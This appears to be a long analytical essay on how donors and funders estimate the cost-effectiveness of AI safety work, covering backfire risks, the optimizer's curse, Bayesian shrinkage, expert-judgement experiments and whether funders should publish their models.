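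Advocacy may also polarise the public. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* points to climate change, where half the public became much more sceptical, for reasons that are still unclear, even as the evidence and expert opinion converged. A few activists can also affect how people see a whole movement. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Dickens found some evidence that violent protests, unlike peaceful ones, backfire.

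*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while campaigners talked more about extinction. Much else changed in those years, so this is weak evidence that the message caused the fall. The article also says that a three-person team at ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures. The message might work well on legislators but badly on voters.

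Even a successful campaign could do harm. A weak law might reduce support for further regulation, or a national law might slow careful companies while reckless ones elsewhere carry on. Dickens briefly reviewed historical examples and had the impression that weak rules lead to strong ones more often than not, though he also found cases where they didn't.

Technical research can backfire by making AI look safe enough to release. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and assumes that they are unlikely to release a system while such a problem remains unsolved. On that assumption, solving a legible problem brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems that leaders don't understand. By this argument, work on a problem can change from helpful to harmful once leaders understand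 it, if there are other problems they still don't understand. One commenter doubted that leaders delay releases over legible problems. The Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

*When is AI safety research harmful* adds that whether an intervention helps or harms depends on how safety fails. If failures are gradual, every improvement makes the eventual system a little less dangerous. If a system is either safe or catastrophic, a partial improvement may only persuade a company to release a system that is still catastrophic.

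*A brief list* quotes Karnofsky as putting the odds that such work does good at "worse than 51/49", meaning even closer to fifty-fifty, though he still considers AI safety a high-impact field. *A brief list* puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60 per cent, with little confidence. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, a 60 per cent chance of doing good gives an expected benefit of 20 per cent of the full effect, while a 51 per cent chance gives only 2 per cent. A donor who can't tell 51 from 60 per cent is therefore unsure of the expected benefit by a factor of ten from this input alone.

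Researchers can test some of the early effects, for example by surveying people before and after they see a message, or by trying a campaign in one place first. In 2025 the AI Safety and Governance Fund was testing messages through online advertisements, but slowly, because it was short of money. Nobody can run a similar test of whether a law passed this year will make governments race harder in five years. In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks about backfire risks, the compiler doubts that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects, including those nobody has thought of yet, precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad without making an arbitrary choice. If that is right, grantmakers who rely on judgement face this problem as much as modellers do.

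### Interventions that depend on one another

The value of drafting a bill depends on who argues for it. Dickens expects drafters to learn from policy researchers which rules might work, and from advocates which rules legislators would support. Advocates in turn do better with a finished bill to offer. Suppose the chances that a law passes are as follows:

| | No draft | Finished draft |
|---|---|---|
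| No advocates | 1% | 2% |
| Advocates | 3% | 10% |

Drafting the law raises its chance of passing by 1 percentage point without advocates and by 7 points with them. If the law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 basis points, drafting it lowers the risk by 0.05 basis points in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Advocacy raises the law's chance of passing by 2 points without a draft and by 8 with one. Together the two projects add 9 points, but a modeller who evaluates each as if the other did not exist will credit them with 3 points in total, and one who assumes each time that the other will happen will credit them with 15.

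Broad kinds of work can also affect each other's impact. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, a week-long attempt from May 2025 to compare organisations, separates "guarding" (tests, audits and policies that hold back unsafe systems) from "robustness" (methods that make the systems themselves safer). Guarding may give robustness work more time, and better robustness methods may make guarding more effective.

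Fifty organisations form 1,225 pairs, so nobody will estimate every interaction. A modeller can instead compare a few combinations, such as a drafter alone with a drafter and two advocates, and state which other groups she expects to keep working. A donor can then see whether to look for a second funder before paying for the draft.

### Estimates that go out of date

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, replied to Trazzi that the speed of change in AI safety makes impact hard to quantify. A line of technical research such as interpretability can become popular and fall out of favour within a few years. An organisation with close ties to one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. GiveWell relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Zabel's example was the malaria trial by Cissé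 and colleagues, which took eight years from start to publication.

The article appeared in November 2016, eight years after the rollout began. People were able to act well before then, because the phased rollout ended in 2010 and the World Health Organization recommended the treatment for children under five in 2012. The results also stayed useful because the disease and the drugs remained similar. AI changes much faster. If events have a 30 per cent chance each year of overturning an estimate, one that takes eight years to produce has about a 6 per cent chance of being current when it appears, compared with about 91 per cent for one that takes three months.

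Fast-changing conditions therefore favour short models that someone can rerun. Dickens now considers his own 2016 calculation about animal advocacy aimed at AI developers outdated, because people know so much more about AI. In Trazzi's thread, Dickens also mentioned a recent rough model that compared an animal-welfare benchmark with ordinary animal advocacy. About two hours later Artūrs Kaņepājs, who had worked on the benchmark, replied that the benchmark had cost roughly $30,000, about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Cost estimates are much easier to correct than effect estimates, but a tenfold error is well worth fixing. In the same thread, Chen compared AI safety to early-stage venture funding, where investors bet on unproven teams because they have little data to analyse.

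### How much is the future worth?

Even perfect forecasts would not resolve all of the disagreement, because some of it is about population ethics, including whether it is good to bring additional happy people into existence. Zabel listed that question among those that complicate any comparison between GiveWell's charities and work aimed at the long-run future, along with the question of how many beings that future may contain.

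At the low end of Trazzi's illustrative range, $10 million would lower the risk of extinction by 1 basis point (0.01 percentage points). Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that would prevent 800,000 deaths in expectation, at $12.50 each. If a donor also counts a trillion future people who would otherwise never live, the cost per life falls by a factor of more than 100, to about 10 cents.

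The value of the future cancels out when we compare two projects that reduce the same extinction risk at the same time, but not when we compare a project that prevents extinction with one that improves the future that follows. *A brief list* adds the complication that preventing human extinction is worth less if future AI systems matter morally themselves, because something of value might survive us.

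More data won't settle these questions, but a modeller doesn't have to answer them. She can report results in basis points and let readers decide what a basis point is worth. A donor comparing AI safety with malaria treatment will still have to decide that.

### Estimates for a stated worldview

Nanda proposed choosing a few clusters of beliefs and estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under each. Such estimates would help with a choice that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, describes. Having only a few leading AI companies makes it easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, but it also leaves an extremely powerful technology in very few hands. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, said that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. People at the high end may accept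 concentrated power in exchange for safety, while those at the low end would expect keeping the number of companies small to create more risk than it removes.

Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on one of two projects. Project A campaigns for a law that limits the most advanced AI to a few supervised companies. Project B pays for audits that look for secret loyalties, where an AI has been covertly trained to serve one person. The figures are invented and show how many basis points each project takes off the total risk of either kind of catastrophe.

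| | Loss of control is the main danger | Concentrated power is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A: campaign for the law | 4 | −1 |
| B: audits for secret loyalties | 1 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the first worldview is right, the expected results are:

A: 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

B: *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p*

A and B reduce the risk by the same expected amount when *p* is 50 per cent. A donor who puts *p* at 90 per cent should choose A, because she expects it to reduce the risk by 3.5 basis points and B to reduce it by 1.1. If she puts *p* at 10 per cent, she should choose B, because she expects it to reduce the risk by 1.9 basis points and A to raise it by 0.5.

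If an evaluator averages these two donors' views and publishes a single figure for each project, both projects get 1.5 basis points and look equal, although each donor has a strong reason to prefer one of them. The average also hides the risk that A does harm. A donor who gives each worldview a 50 per cent chance and dislikes that risk could split her money between the projects. If returns are constant, she would get 2.5 basis points under the first worldview and 0.5 under the second. Finally, the average hides how much she could gain by learning more. If she could find out which worldview is right before choosing, she would expect 3 basis points instead of 1.5, the same gain she would get from a second million dollars.

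Conditional estimates also have limits. Five beliefs that could each be true or false produce 32 combinations, so the evaluator has to pick a few that real people hold. Each number in the table is still a guess, and someone who finds a worldview implausible may guess badly about what it implies. It would help if people who hold each view filled in its column.

*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* did a version of this without numbers. It suggests that donors favour guarding if they doubt that outsiders can make AI systems safer, and robustness if they expect checks to fail against advanced models or to depend too much on politics. Some donors can choose on that basis, but the advice can't show how sure a donor needs to be.

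### Relative comparisons and later checks

Relative comparisons work well for two teams that want to draft the same kind of bill, because the uncertainties they share cancel out. A and B still need a separate estimate for each worldview, because A is four times as good as B under one and harmful under the other.

Milestones let a funder check the early links in a model. Suppose she makes 20 grants to drafting teams and predicts that each has a 30 per cent chance of getting a clause into a bill within 18 months. She should expect about six successes. If only one team succeeds, she was almost certainly too optimistic, because if each team had an independent 30 per cent chance, one or none would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. She can then lower that estimate in her next model.

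Reaching a milestone provides no information about the later steps between an intervention and its impact. RLHF would have passed almost any milestone check, because it worked and AI companies adopted it, but safety researchers still disagree about whether developing it early made the world safer.

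## Do rough estimates lead to better choices?

Estimates are useful to a donor if they lead her to better options than she would have picked without them. Even very inaccurate estimates can do that, but their errors also make the top-ranked option look far better than it is.

### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, someone chooses among three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks the alternative with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets zero, even though none of the individual estimates is biased.

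Suppose a donor has rough estimates for twenty AI safety interventions. The natural logarithms of their true effectiveness follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, so nine in ten interventions lie between a fifth of the median and five times the median. The errors in her estimates are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 on the same logarithmic scale, so one estimate in ten is wrong by more than a factor of 27. The rest of the calculation uses the fact that the highest of twenty draws from a standard normal curve is 1.87 on average.

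standard deviation of the estimates' logarithms = √(1² + 2²) = 2.24

logarithm of the top estimate = 1.87 × 2.24 ≈ 4.17, so the option looks e^4.17 ≈ 65 times as good as the typical one

share of the estimates' variance that comes from real differences = 1² ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.2

logarithm of the chosen option's true value = 0.2 × 4.17 ≈ 0.83, so it is really e^0.83 ≈ 2.3 times as good

With perfect estimates, she would have found an option e^1.87 ≈ 6.5 times as good as the typical one. All these multiples are exponentials of average logarithms, so they are typical results, not means. The mean amount of good done by a donor who follows her estimates is about 2.1 times the mean for one who picks at random.

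She should therefore discount the top figure heavily, since it is 28 times too high. But she should still use the ranking, because her choice will turn out worse than the typical option only about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a random pick. The table shows how this changes with the size of the errors.

| Standard deviation of the errors | One estimate in ten is wrong by more than | Top option looks | Top option really is |
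|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no error | 6.5 times typical | 6.5 times typical |
| 1 | 5 times | 14 times | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 27 times | 65 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 720 times | 2,200 times | 1.6 times |

Considering more options leads to a better choice, even though it exaggerates the top option's value more. With a hundred options instead of twenty and the same errors, the top option looks about 270 times as good as the typical one but is actually about 3.1 times as good.

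One remedy is to have a second team estimate the winner's value without seeing the first figure. The second team's errors played no part in choosing the winner, so its estimate would typically be about 2.3 times the typical value instead of 65. Statisticians with enough data do something similar, using one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several such corrections and finds that splitting the data works best when the options are similar, while uncorrected estimates do best when the true differences are large. In a 2007 correction to their article, Smith and Winkler also confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

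### How far to shrink an estimate

A modeller can also correct the figure with a formula. She moves each estimate towards the average for that kind of option, and moves it further the noisier it is:

adjusted logarithm = average + *k* × (estimated logarithm − average)

*k* = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

This is Bayesian shrinkage, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism". If every estimate is equally noisy, *k* is the same for all of them and the ranking doesn't change, but it can change if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a speculative campaign looks 50 times as good as the typical option, with errors of standard deviation 2, and a well-studied training programme looks 8 times as good, with errors of standard deviation 0.5. Then *k* is 0.2 for the campaign and 0.8 for the programme.

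campaign: 50^0.2 ≈ 2.2 times typical

programme: 8^0.8 ≈ 5.3 times typical

The programme is the better choice, although its first estimate was six times lower.

The donor doesn't know *k*, so she has to estimate it. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A statistician published much the same idea a year later and describes both articles in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The method treats the options as a sample from one population and estimates how much that population varies. In the example, the donor would find that the logarithms of her estimates have a variance of about 5, subtract the 4 that she attributes to error, and conclude that true values have a variance of 1. But with only twenty estimates, the 5 is uncertain by about 1.6 either way, so the variance of the true values could easily be close to zero or as high as 2.6. She also has to know how large her errors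 are, and nobody has measured them for AI safety.

### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised donors who rank charities by explicit formulas with many guessed inputs. He imagined someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but whose wild guess is that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If that person ranked the options by raw estimates, they would leave the child to drown. Ranking this way would also reward charities for withholding details that might lower a flattering estimate.

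Karnofsky took his example of a better method from BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site whose formula at the time gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70. Using ten is a judgement call, and Karnofsky believed the site had once used a larger number and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

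For charities, Karnofsky used the shrinkage rule, which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, worked out for him. Suppose past experience suggests that actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a new action is worth 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1. When the error's standard deviation equals the estimate *X*, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), so once *X* exceeds 1, a larger estimate gives a smaller adjusted value. This was Karnofsky's answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

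That last result assumes that true values follow a normal curve, on which extreme values are almost impossible. If they follow a lognormal curve instead, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed, and estimates tend to be off by the same factor whatever their size, then a higher estimate is always a reason to prefer an option. The discount is still severe. In the donor's example, an estimate of 100 times the typical value shrinks to 2.5 times, and an estimate of 1,000 times shrinks to 4. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Toby Ord objected that neither curve is right for a case like the mugging. He added that health interventions don't quite fit a lognormal curve either, since some do harm and others save money.

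Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates, but thought Karnofsky had mixed up two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. Amodei replied that the objection was practical and very general. Maximising expected value might be the right goal, he wrote, but explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to do well, and heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable.

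The shrinkage formula can't show whether Amodei was right about that, but it does show that a donor should trust a solid estimate more than a shaky one. This matters most when she compares AI safety with malaria treatment, or a speculative campaign with a programme that has a measured record. It is a much weaker objection to comparing two equally speculative AI safety projects, because shrinking both estimates by the same proportion doesn't change which is higher.

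Karnofsky also opposed the common habit of multiplying a suspicious estimate by 10 or 20 per cent to be safe, because such a discount ignores how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from past experience. He doubted that anyone could usually write down the right adjustment. He thought his mind drew on far more past cases than he could list, and that he would be less accurate if he counted only those he could name and justify. He therefore preferred to state an intuition as an intuition and let others challenge it.

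### The case for judgement

Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of reasoning. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* develops a version of this called cluster thinking, which weighs many separate considerations without letting any one of them decide the outcome. A cluster thinker hesitates more when she is less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even after adjusting her probabilities for that doubt.

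The twenty-option example shows why many weak considerations can beat one long calculation. If the donor averages four independent estimates, each as noisy as her original one, the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 to 1. Her pick is then typically 3.7 times as good as the typical option, up from 2.3 times. If the four estimates share many mistakes, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises only to 2.7. People who read the same forums and talk to the same friends may have few independent considerations, even if they have many in total.

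In 2016 Karnofsky set out "hits-based giving" for Open Philanthropy. He expected a few enormous successes to account for most of the good a funder does, and was willing to support work with a 90 per cent chance of failure if the possible success was large enough. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. A funder who insisted on strong evidence would probably have turned both down. Strong evidence also takes money to produce, so other funders tend to have already explored the opportunities that have it.

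Open Philanthropy wanted the person who knew a field best to make most of the decisions in it, because a large committee tends to agree on whatever is easy to defend. It did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Karnofsky feared that staff who had to do so would avoid ideas that take years of reading and conversation to appreciate. His ideal grant starts with a trusted specialist who is excited about someone with an unusual approach and already has thoughtful answers when colleagues ask how it might fail.

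Karnofsky admitted that such a funder risks being overconfident and poorly informed, and that friendships can make it hard to assess a grant objectively. He also acknowledged that famous successes may be a misleading sample, though he argued that few philanthropists have operated on that scale, so there can't be very many forgotten failures. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study this. Even with good records, judging a single grantmaker would take a long time. If one grant in ten is a hit, there is a 12 per cent chance that twenty grants include none, so an excellent grantmaker could look like a bad one for years.

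In AI safety, a few people decide where a lot of money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If that person's judgement is noisy, they will allocate all of that money using noisy estimates that few colleagues have time to check.

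### What modellers say in reply

Modellers answer that a grantmaker who calls a project promising has already made assumptions, even if she hasn't written them down, about its chance of success, the size of the effect and what would happen without the grant. Gavin Leech, a participant in an experiment on valuing research, spelled out his assumptions when asked how he could rate one work as about a hundred billion times as valuable as another. He explained that the first had 100,000 times as many readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times as important and contained 1,000 times as many new ideas. His intuitive rating was the product of these three guesses, and other people could now dispute each of them.

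The optimizer's curse also affects intuitive judgement. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises the Bayesian remedy, but points out that a donor who compares groups by how she feels about them has the same problem, because she too is picking the best of several uncertain impressions. She may find it harder to correct for, since the formula requires a standard deviation and she has none for her feelings. In *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the 2016 essay, Coefficient Giving says it suspects that both its models and its intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic.

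### How consistent are experts' judgements?

Two small experiments tested how consistent expert judgement is. In the first, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers valued 15 documents, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed each researcher two documents at a time, and the researcher stated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each person spent one to two hours on the task.

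The researchers put the documents in fairly similar orders, but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one was than another. One researcher rated the most valuable document about 130,000 times as valuable as the least, while for Leech the ratio was about 4 trillion. They also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers implied, step by step, that a document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33 times. Even Leech, who was trying to be consistent, gave a ratio of 10 by one set of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

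An agreed order, like the ratings in the expert surveys, is not enough for a funder when options differ in cost. Another participant, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition about the value of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply. Most of the value might come from one specific event, such as a funder making a better decision after reading a report.

The second experiment dealt with real AI safety grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare nine grants made four years earlier, so the researchers knew something about the results. Most of them estimated each grant's value in two ways, by comparing grants in pairs and by using a tree that related every grant to a year of Paul Christiano's work. They then settled on a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour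 and revised their estimates. The process took each person two to three hours.

The two methods often gave incompatible answers from the same person. Five researchers used both, and for the first five grants in Sempere's results, 9 of the 25 pairs of 90 per cent intervals did not overlap. If the intervals were well calibrated, each would have a 10 per cent chance of excluding the true value, so a pair would have at most a 20 per cent chance of not overlapping. The researchers' intervals were probably too narrow, as Sempere also concluded, although he noted that his instructions may have left some of them unsure whether to estimate actual or expected value.

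After the discussion, most of the estimates agreed. For a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, all six intervals overlapped, though one ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost any estimate. Sempere treats the agreement as only weak evidence of accuracy, because people may have learned from one another or gone along with the group. He suggests having a separate group make estimates for comparison.

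Before the discussion, one researcher attributed 71 per cent of the nine grants' total value to the Oxford grant, which received about a tenth of the money. If he was right, a dollar in that grant did roughly seven times as much good as the average dollar across all nine, and a funder who knew this in advance could have gained a great deal.

Each experiment had six participants, and Sempere chose people whose judgement he trusted. He guesses that funders are just as inconsistent, but he didn't test any, and a specialist who spends weeks on a grant should do better than someone who spends minutes. He also works on estimation tools, so he has some incentive to find that unaided judgement is poor. Still, a standard deviation of 2 for the errors doesn't look too large. With errors of that size, two estimates of the same thing would differ by more than a factor of 6.7 half the time.

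### An explicit model with two mistakes

Sempere preferred explicit models for important decisions because others can see and challenge their parts. As an example, he made a quick estimate for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which received the Oxford grant. He supposed a 12 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it would then be built in Britain and a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind would build it. In that case, he thought GovAI might raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent, mainly because Allan Dafoe had moved from GovAI to a senior position at DeepMind. He concluded that GovAI reduced existential risk by 8.1 basis points.

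That figure is half what his inputs imply, because it is multiplied by the starting 50 per cent even though the gain of 5 percentage points already accounts for that.

his calculation: 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.00081, or 8.1 basis points

without the extra factor: 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 52 basis points, which seems about ten times too high. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. His ranges have means of about 9, 25, 90 and 2.7 per cent, which multiply to between 5 and 6 basis points. The ranges therefore lower the estimate by about two-thirds, although Sempere believed they had raised it sixfold.

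Anyone can find these mistakes in a few minutes because every step of the model is public. Nobody could check a grantmaker's feeling that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity in the same way. But publishing a model only helps if somebody checks it, since a reader who trusted the published figure of 52 basis points would have been worse off than one who had seen no number.

### Using a model alongside judgement

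A grantmaker can combine a model with her own judgement. Suppose her impressions of the twenty interventions have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 2 for the model. Using only her judgement, she would typically pick an option 2.8 times as good as the typical one. If she combined the two and gave more weight to her own view, her pick would typically be 3.3 times as good. The model improves her choice, despite being less accurate, as long as its errors are independent of hers. If she fills it in with her own guesses, it shares many of her errors and adds less, though it may still reveal contradictions among those guesses.

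Some large funders combine the two in roughly this way for global health. GiveWell calls cost-effectiveness the most important single input when it evaluates a programme's impact, but never bases a decision on it alone. It builds models partly to make sure its staff think through the relevant issues. It also compares every programme it evaluates with a benchmark, the value of giving cash to people in poverty.

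Coefficient Giving does the same kind of calculation for speculative grants. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* gives a simplified example in which a team needed $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that regulators would validate the scanner, use it and then reduce the lead in paint. They concluded that the project would, in expectation, remove 0.16 per cent of the world's lead burden, equivalent to about 23,000 years of healthy life. That is about 6,500 units of benefit per dollar, where one unit is the value of an extra dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's minimum is about 2,000, so it made the grant.

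The estimate could be three times too high and the grant would still pass. An overestimate that large would not be surprising given the optimizer's curse, although the other grants competing for the money presumably have inflated estimates too. In this example a funder used an explicit model to help make a decision, but we can't tell whether the staff would have turned the grant down without it. The example also shows that hits-based giving is compatible with calculation, since under the same rule a 10 per cent chance of 30,000 units per dollar counts as much as a near-certain 3,000.

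Dickens's planned donation to PauseAI US is a smaller example from AI safety. His model of messages to legislators was one reason he chose the group, but he had others.

### Checking forecasts afterwards

Coefficient Giving now asks its staff to forecast each grant's odds of success and track the results. It also won't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like, which is stricter than the 2016 essay. It reports both successes and disappointments among its past grants. Its support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory contributed to work that won a Nobel Prize, but gene drives against malaria haven't yet saved any lives, and most of the pandemic-preparedness funding that its grantees sought never came.

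Some forecasts about AI safety work can now be compared with results. The *AI 2027* video got about 180 times as many views as the top of 80,000 Hours' forecast range, and the animal-welfare benchmark in Dickens's rough model cost about a tenth of what he had assumed. Both errors made the projects look worse than they were. Two cases are too few to show which way such models usually err. But views and costs are among the easiest inputs to estimate, and estimates of the chance that a law passes or a safety method works are unlikely to be more accurate.

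## Should the models be public?

A funder can build models without publishing them. Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* found only three AI grants featured on Longview's public pages, too few to show how it chooses grants. Much of a model's benefit to a grantmaker, such as spotting contradictions among her own guesses, comes from building it, so that benefit is not a reason to publish it.

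Advocates of public models expect four further benefits: outsiders can correct errors, people who disagree can find which input they disagree about, small donors and newcomers get guidance, and projects learn how funders judge them. Error correction is the easiest to test because several corrections are on record.

### What have readers corrected?

In Trazzi's thread, Artūrs Kaņepājs reported a tenfold lower cost for his animal-welfare benchmark. If nothing else changes, that makes the benchmark ten times as cost-effective in Dickens's rough model. But Kaņepājs left out the cost of earlier work that the benchmark built on and what AI companies might spend on adopting it, which he said could be a lot. Someone who counts those costs would make a smaller correction.

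Dickens had also written that nobody had tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety organisations. Another reader pointed to Sempere's 2021 work, and Dickens agreed within an hour to edit his answer. The correction didn't change any estimates, but it showed anyone planning a first attempt that they could start from Sempere's.

The reader who could not find the ability weights in the Center for AI Safety's code didn't change any result either. The published figure of 84 research years for the baseline scientist already includes the tenfold ability, so the weight was presumably somewhere he hadn't looked. His question was still worth asking, because if the model had used the setting of 1 that he found, the baseline would have been 17 research years per $1 million instead of 170, slightly below the center's summer course at 19.

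The video comparison by Abramovitch and Chen drew the largest corrections. Some came before publication, because Abramovitch had asked creators for their data. Two of these lowered the score of the creator who supplied them. Rational Animations told him it had spent $4.4 million, when he had put the figure at about $3.5 million. Drew Spartz told him that people watch 30 to 35 per cent of a typical AI Species video, not 50 per cent.

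Abramovitch also tried to reach Robert Miles, but Miles missed his messages. Four days after publication, Miles commented that the comparison underrated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. That claim has two parts:

- **Viewing time.** Abramovitch had estimated 31.6 million minutes. Miles's own channel had 46 million, and he estimated another 97 million for videos about AI that he had made with the channel Computerphile.
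- **Cost.** Abramovitch had assumed $1 million. Miles thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants.

Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's time, at $100,000 a year for ten years. If so, only the viewing time needs correcting, and the factor falls to between 3.8 and 4.5. Even that is too high if Computerphile's production costs should also be counted, since other people run that channel. Still, the published viewing time was too low even for Miles's own channel, and private contact had not uncovered the error.

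Publication also let rivals check the figures, and they have a reason to report errors in a competitor's favor. Trazzi reported the miscounted views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which had only about 1 million of its own. If the $500,000 cost covers only the podcast, its score falls from about 35 views per dollar to 2. An evaluator who checks figures only with the project concerned may never hear about such an error. The optimizer's curse makes these errors especially likely at the top of a ranking.

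### Finding the input that people disagree about

Trazzi first gave his TikTok clips a fidelity weight of 0.9, nearly as high as the 1 for Robert Miles's videos. Neel Nanda could challenge that number without judging the whole model, and he objected that people scroll through TikTok half-attentively. Trazzi then noticed that Abramovitch had given even Cognitive Revolution only 0.5. He halved the weight for his clips, which halved their estimate.

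Trazzi and Abramovitch still disagreed about how to count the cost of Trazzi's time. Trazzi wanted to count the four weeks that his grant had covered, which came to $8,000 at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip, or $26,000, because otherwise a creator could improve his score by not paying himself for a while. More data would not resolve the disagreement, but a donor can see that it is about unpaid time and decide for herself.

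### Guidance for donors and projects

A commenter on the video comparison wrote that groups that promote effective giving badly lack such tools. When a donor asks them about AI safety, they have only been able to say that an evaluator supported a certain organisation. The donor can't tell from this whether the evaluator's values or beliefs about AI resemble her own.

*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes a related worry, that if the large funders have all passed over a project, a small donor may suspect they know something bad about it. But the funders may have run out of time, or the project may never have applied. Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a research group that got its first money through Manifund, but had not funded several similar groups, and a donor could not find out why. The applicants may not know either. The director of the Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy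 had turned down, said he did not know what criteria the funder used.

A rejected project could use a published model to answer such questions only if the funder had based its decision on the model. GiveWell considers more than cost-effectiveness, and a funder who doubts a founder's competence is unlikely to say so in a public spreadsheet. The project might then spend a year lowering its costs when it was rejected for another reason. A short, honest explanation may be more useful to projects than a model.

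### Why do large funders keep their estimates private?

Chen suggested in Trazzi's thread that Open Philanthropy and Longview have little incentive to publish, because they will get their money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism. This explains why they don't publish but doesn't justify it, since publication mainly benefits other donors and projects. It suggests that someone else will have to publish models, or that donors will have to ask for them.

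He also thought that few people are good at this kind of analysis, and that those who are need a thick skin to criticise others in a small field where everyone knows everyone. Abramovitch soon assured Trazzi that he was not out to get him. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* suggests letting verified experts comment anonymously, or showing their combined feedback only to donors or to the organisation concerned. Experts could also pick from ready-made verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team". That would protect the critics, but a project can't do much to answer criticism without details.

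Claire Zabel thought that far fewer small and medium-sized donors would respond to estimates in AI safety than in global health. The amount those donors give affects whether a public model is worth its cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model costs $50,000 to make and publish, and its potential readers give a total of $1 million a year. If a tenth of that money moves to work that is one and a half times as good, the gain is worth $50,000 of ordinary work, which just covers the cost of the model. If those donors give $100 million instead, the gain is $5 million.

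The audience has probably grown since she wrote in September 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that up to $40 billion a year in new money depended on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Chen (2026) writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. He also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years, since much of the funding for AI safety would then be lost too. One person he consulted guessed more than 10 per cent.

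The case for making the models public depends on how many people hold the money, not on the total alone. Advisers can show a private model to each of ten donors, but there won't be enough advisers for thousands of AI company employees who each have a few hundred thousand dollars to give. A public model can serve those the advisers can't reach.

### Misquotation, gaming and opponents

Rethink Priorities had reason to fear that readers would take its private scores too seriously. Mox advertised its fellowship for video makers with a single figure for viewer-minutes per dollar and no range. But careless estimates are already public. A donor who searches for the cost of reducing AI risk can find Longterm Wiki's price list, and if careful estimates stay private, she may have nothing better to compare it with.

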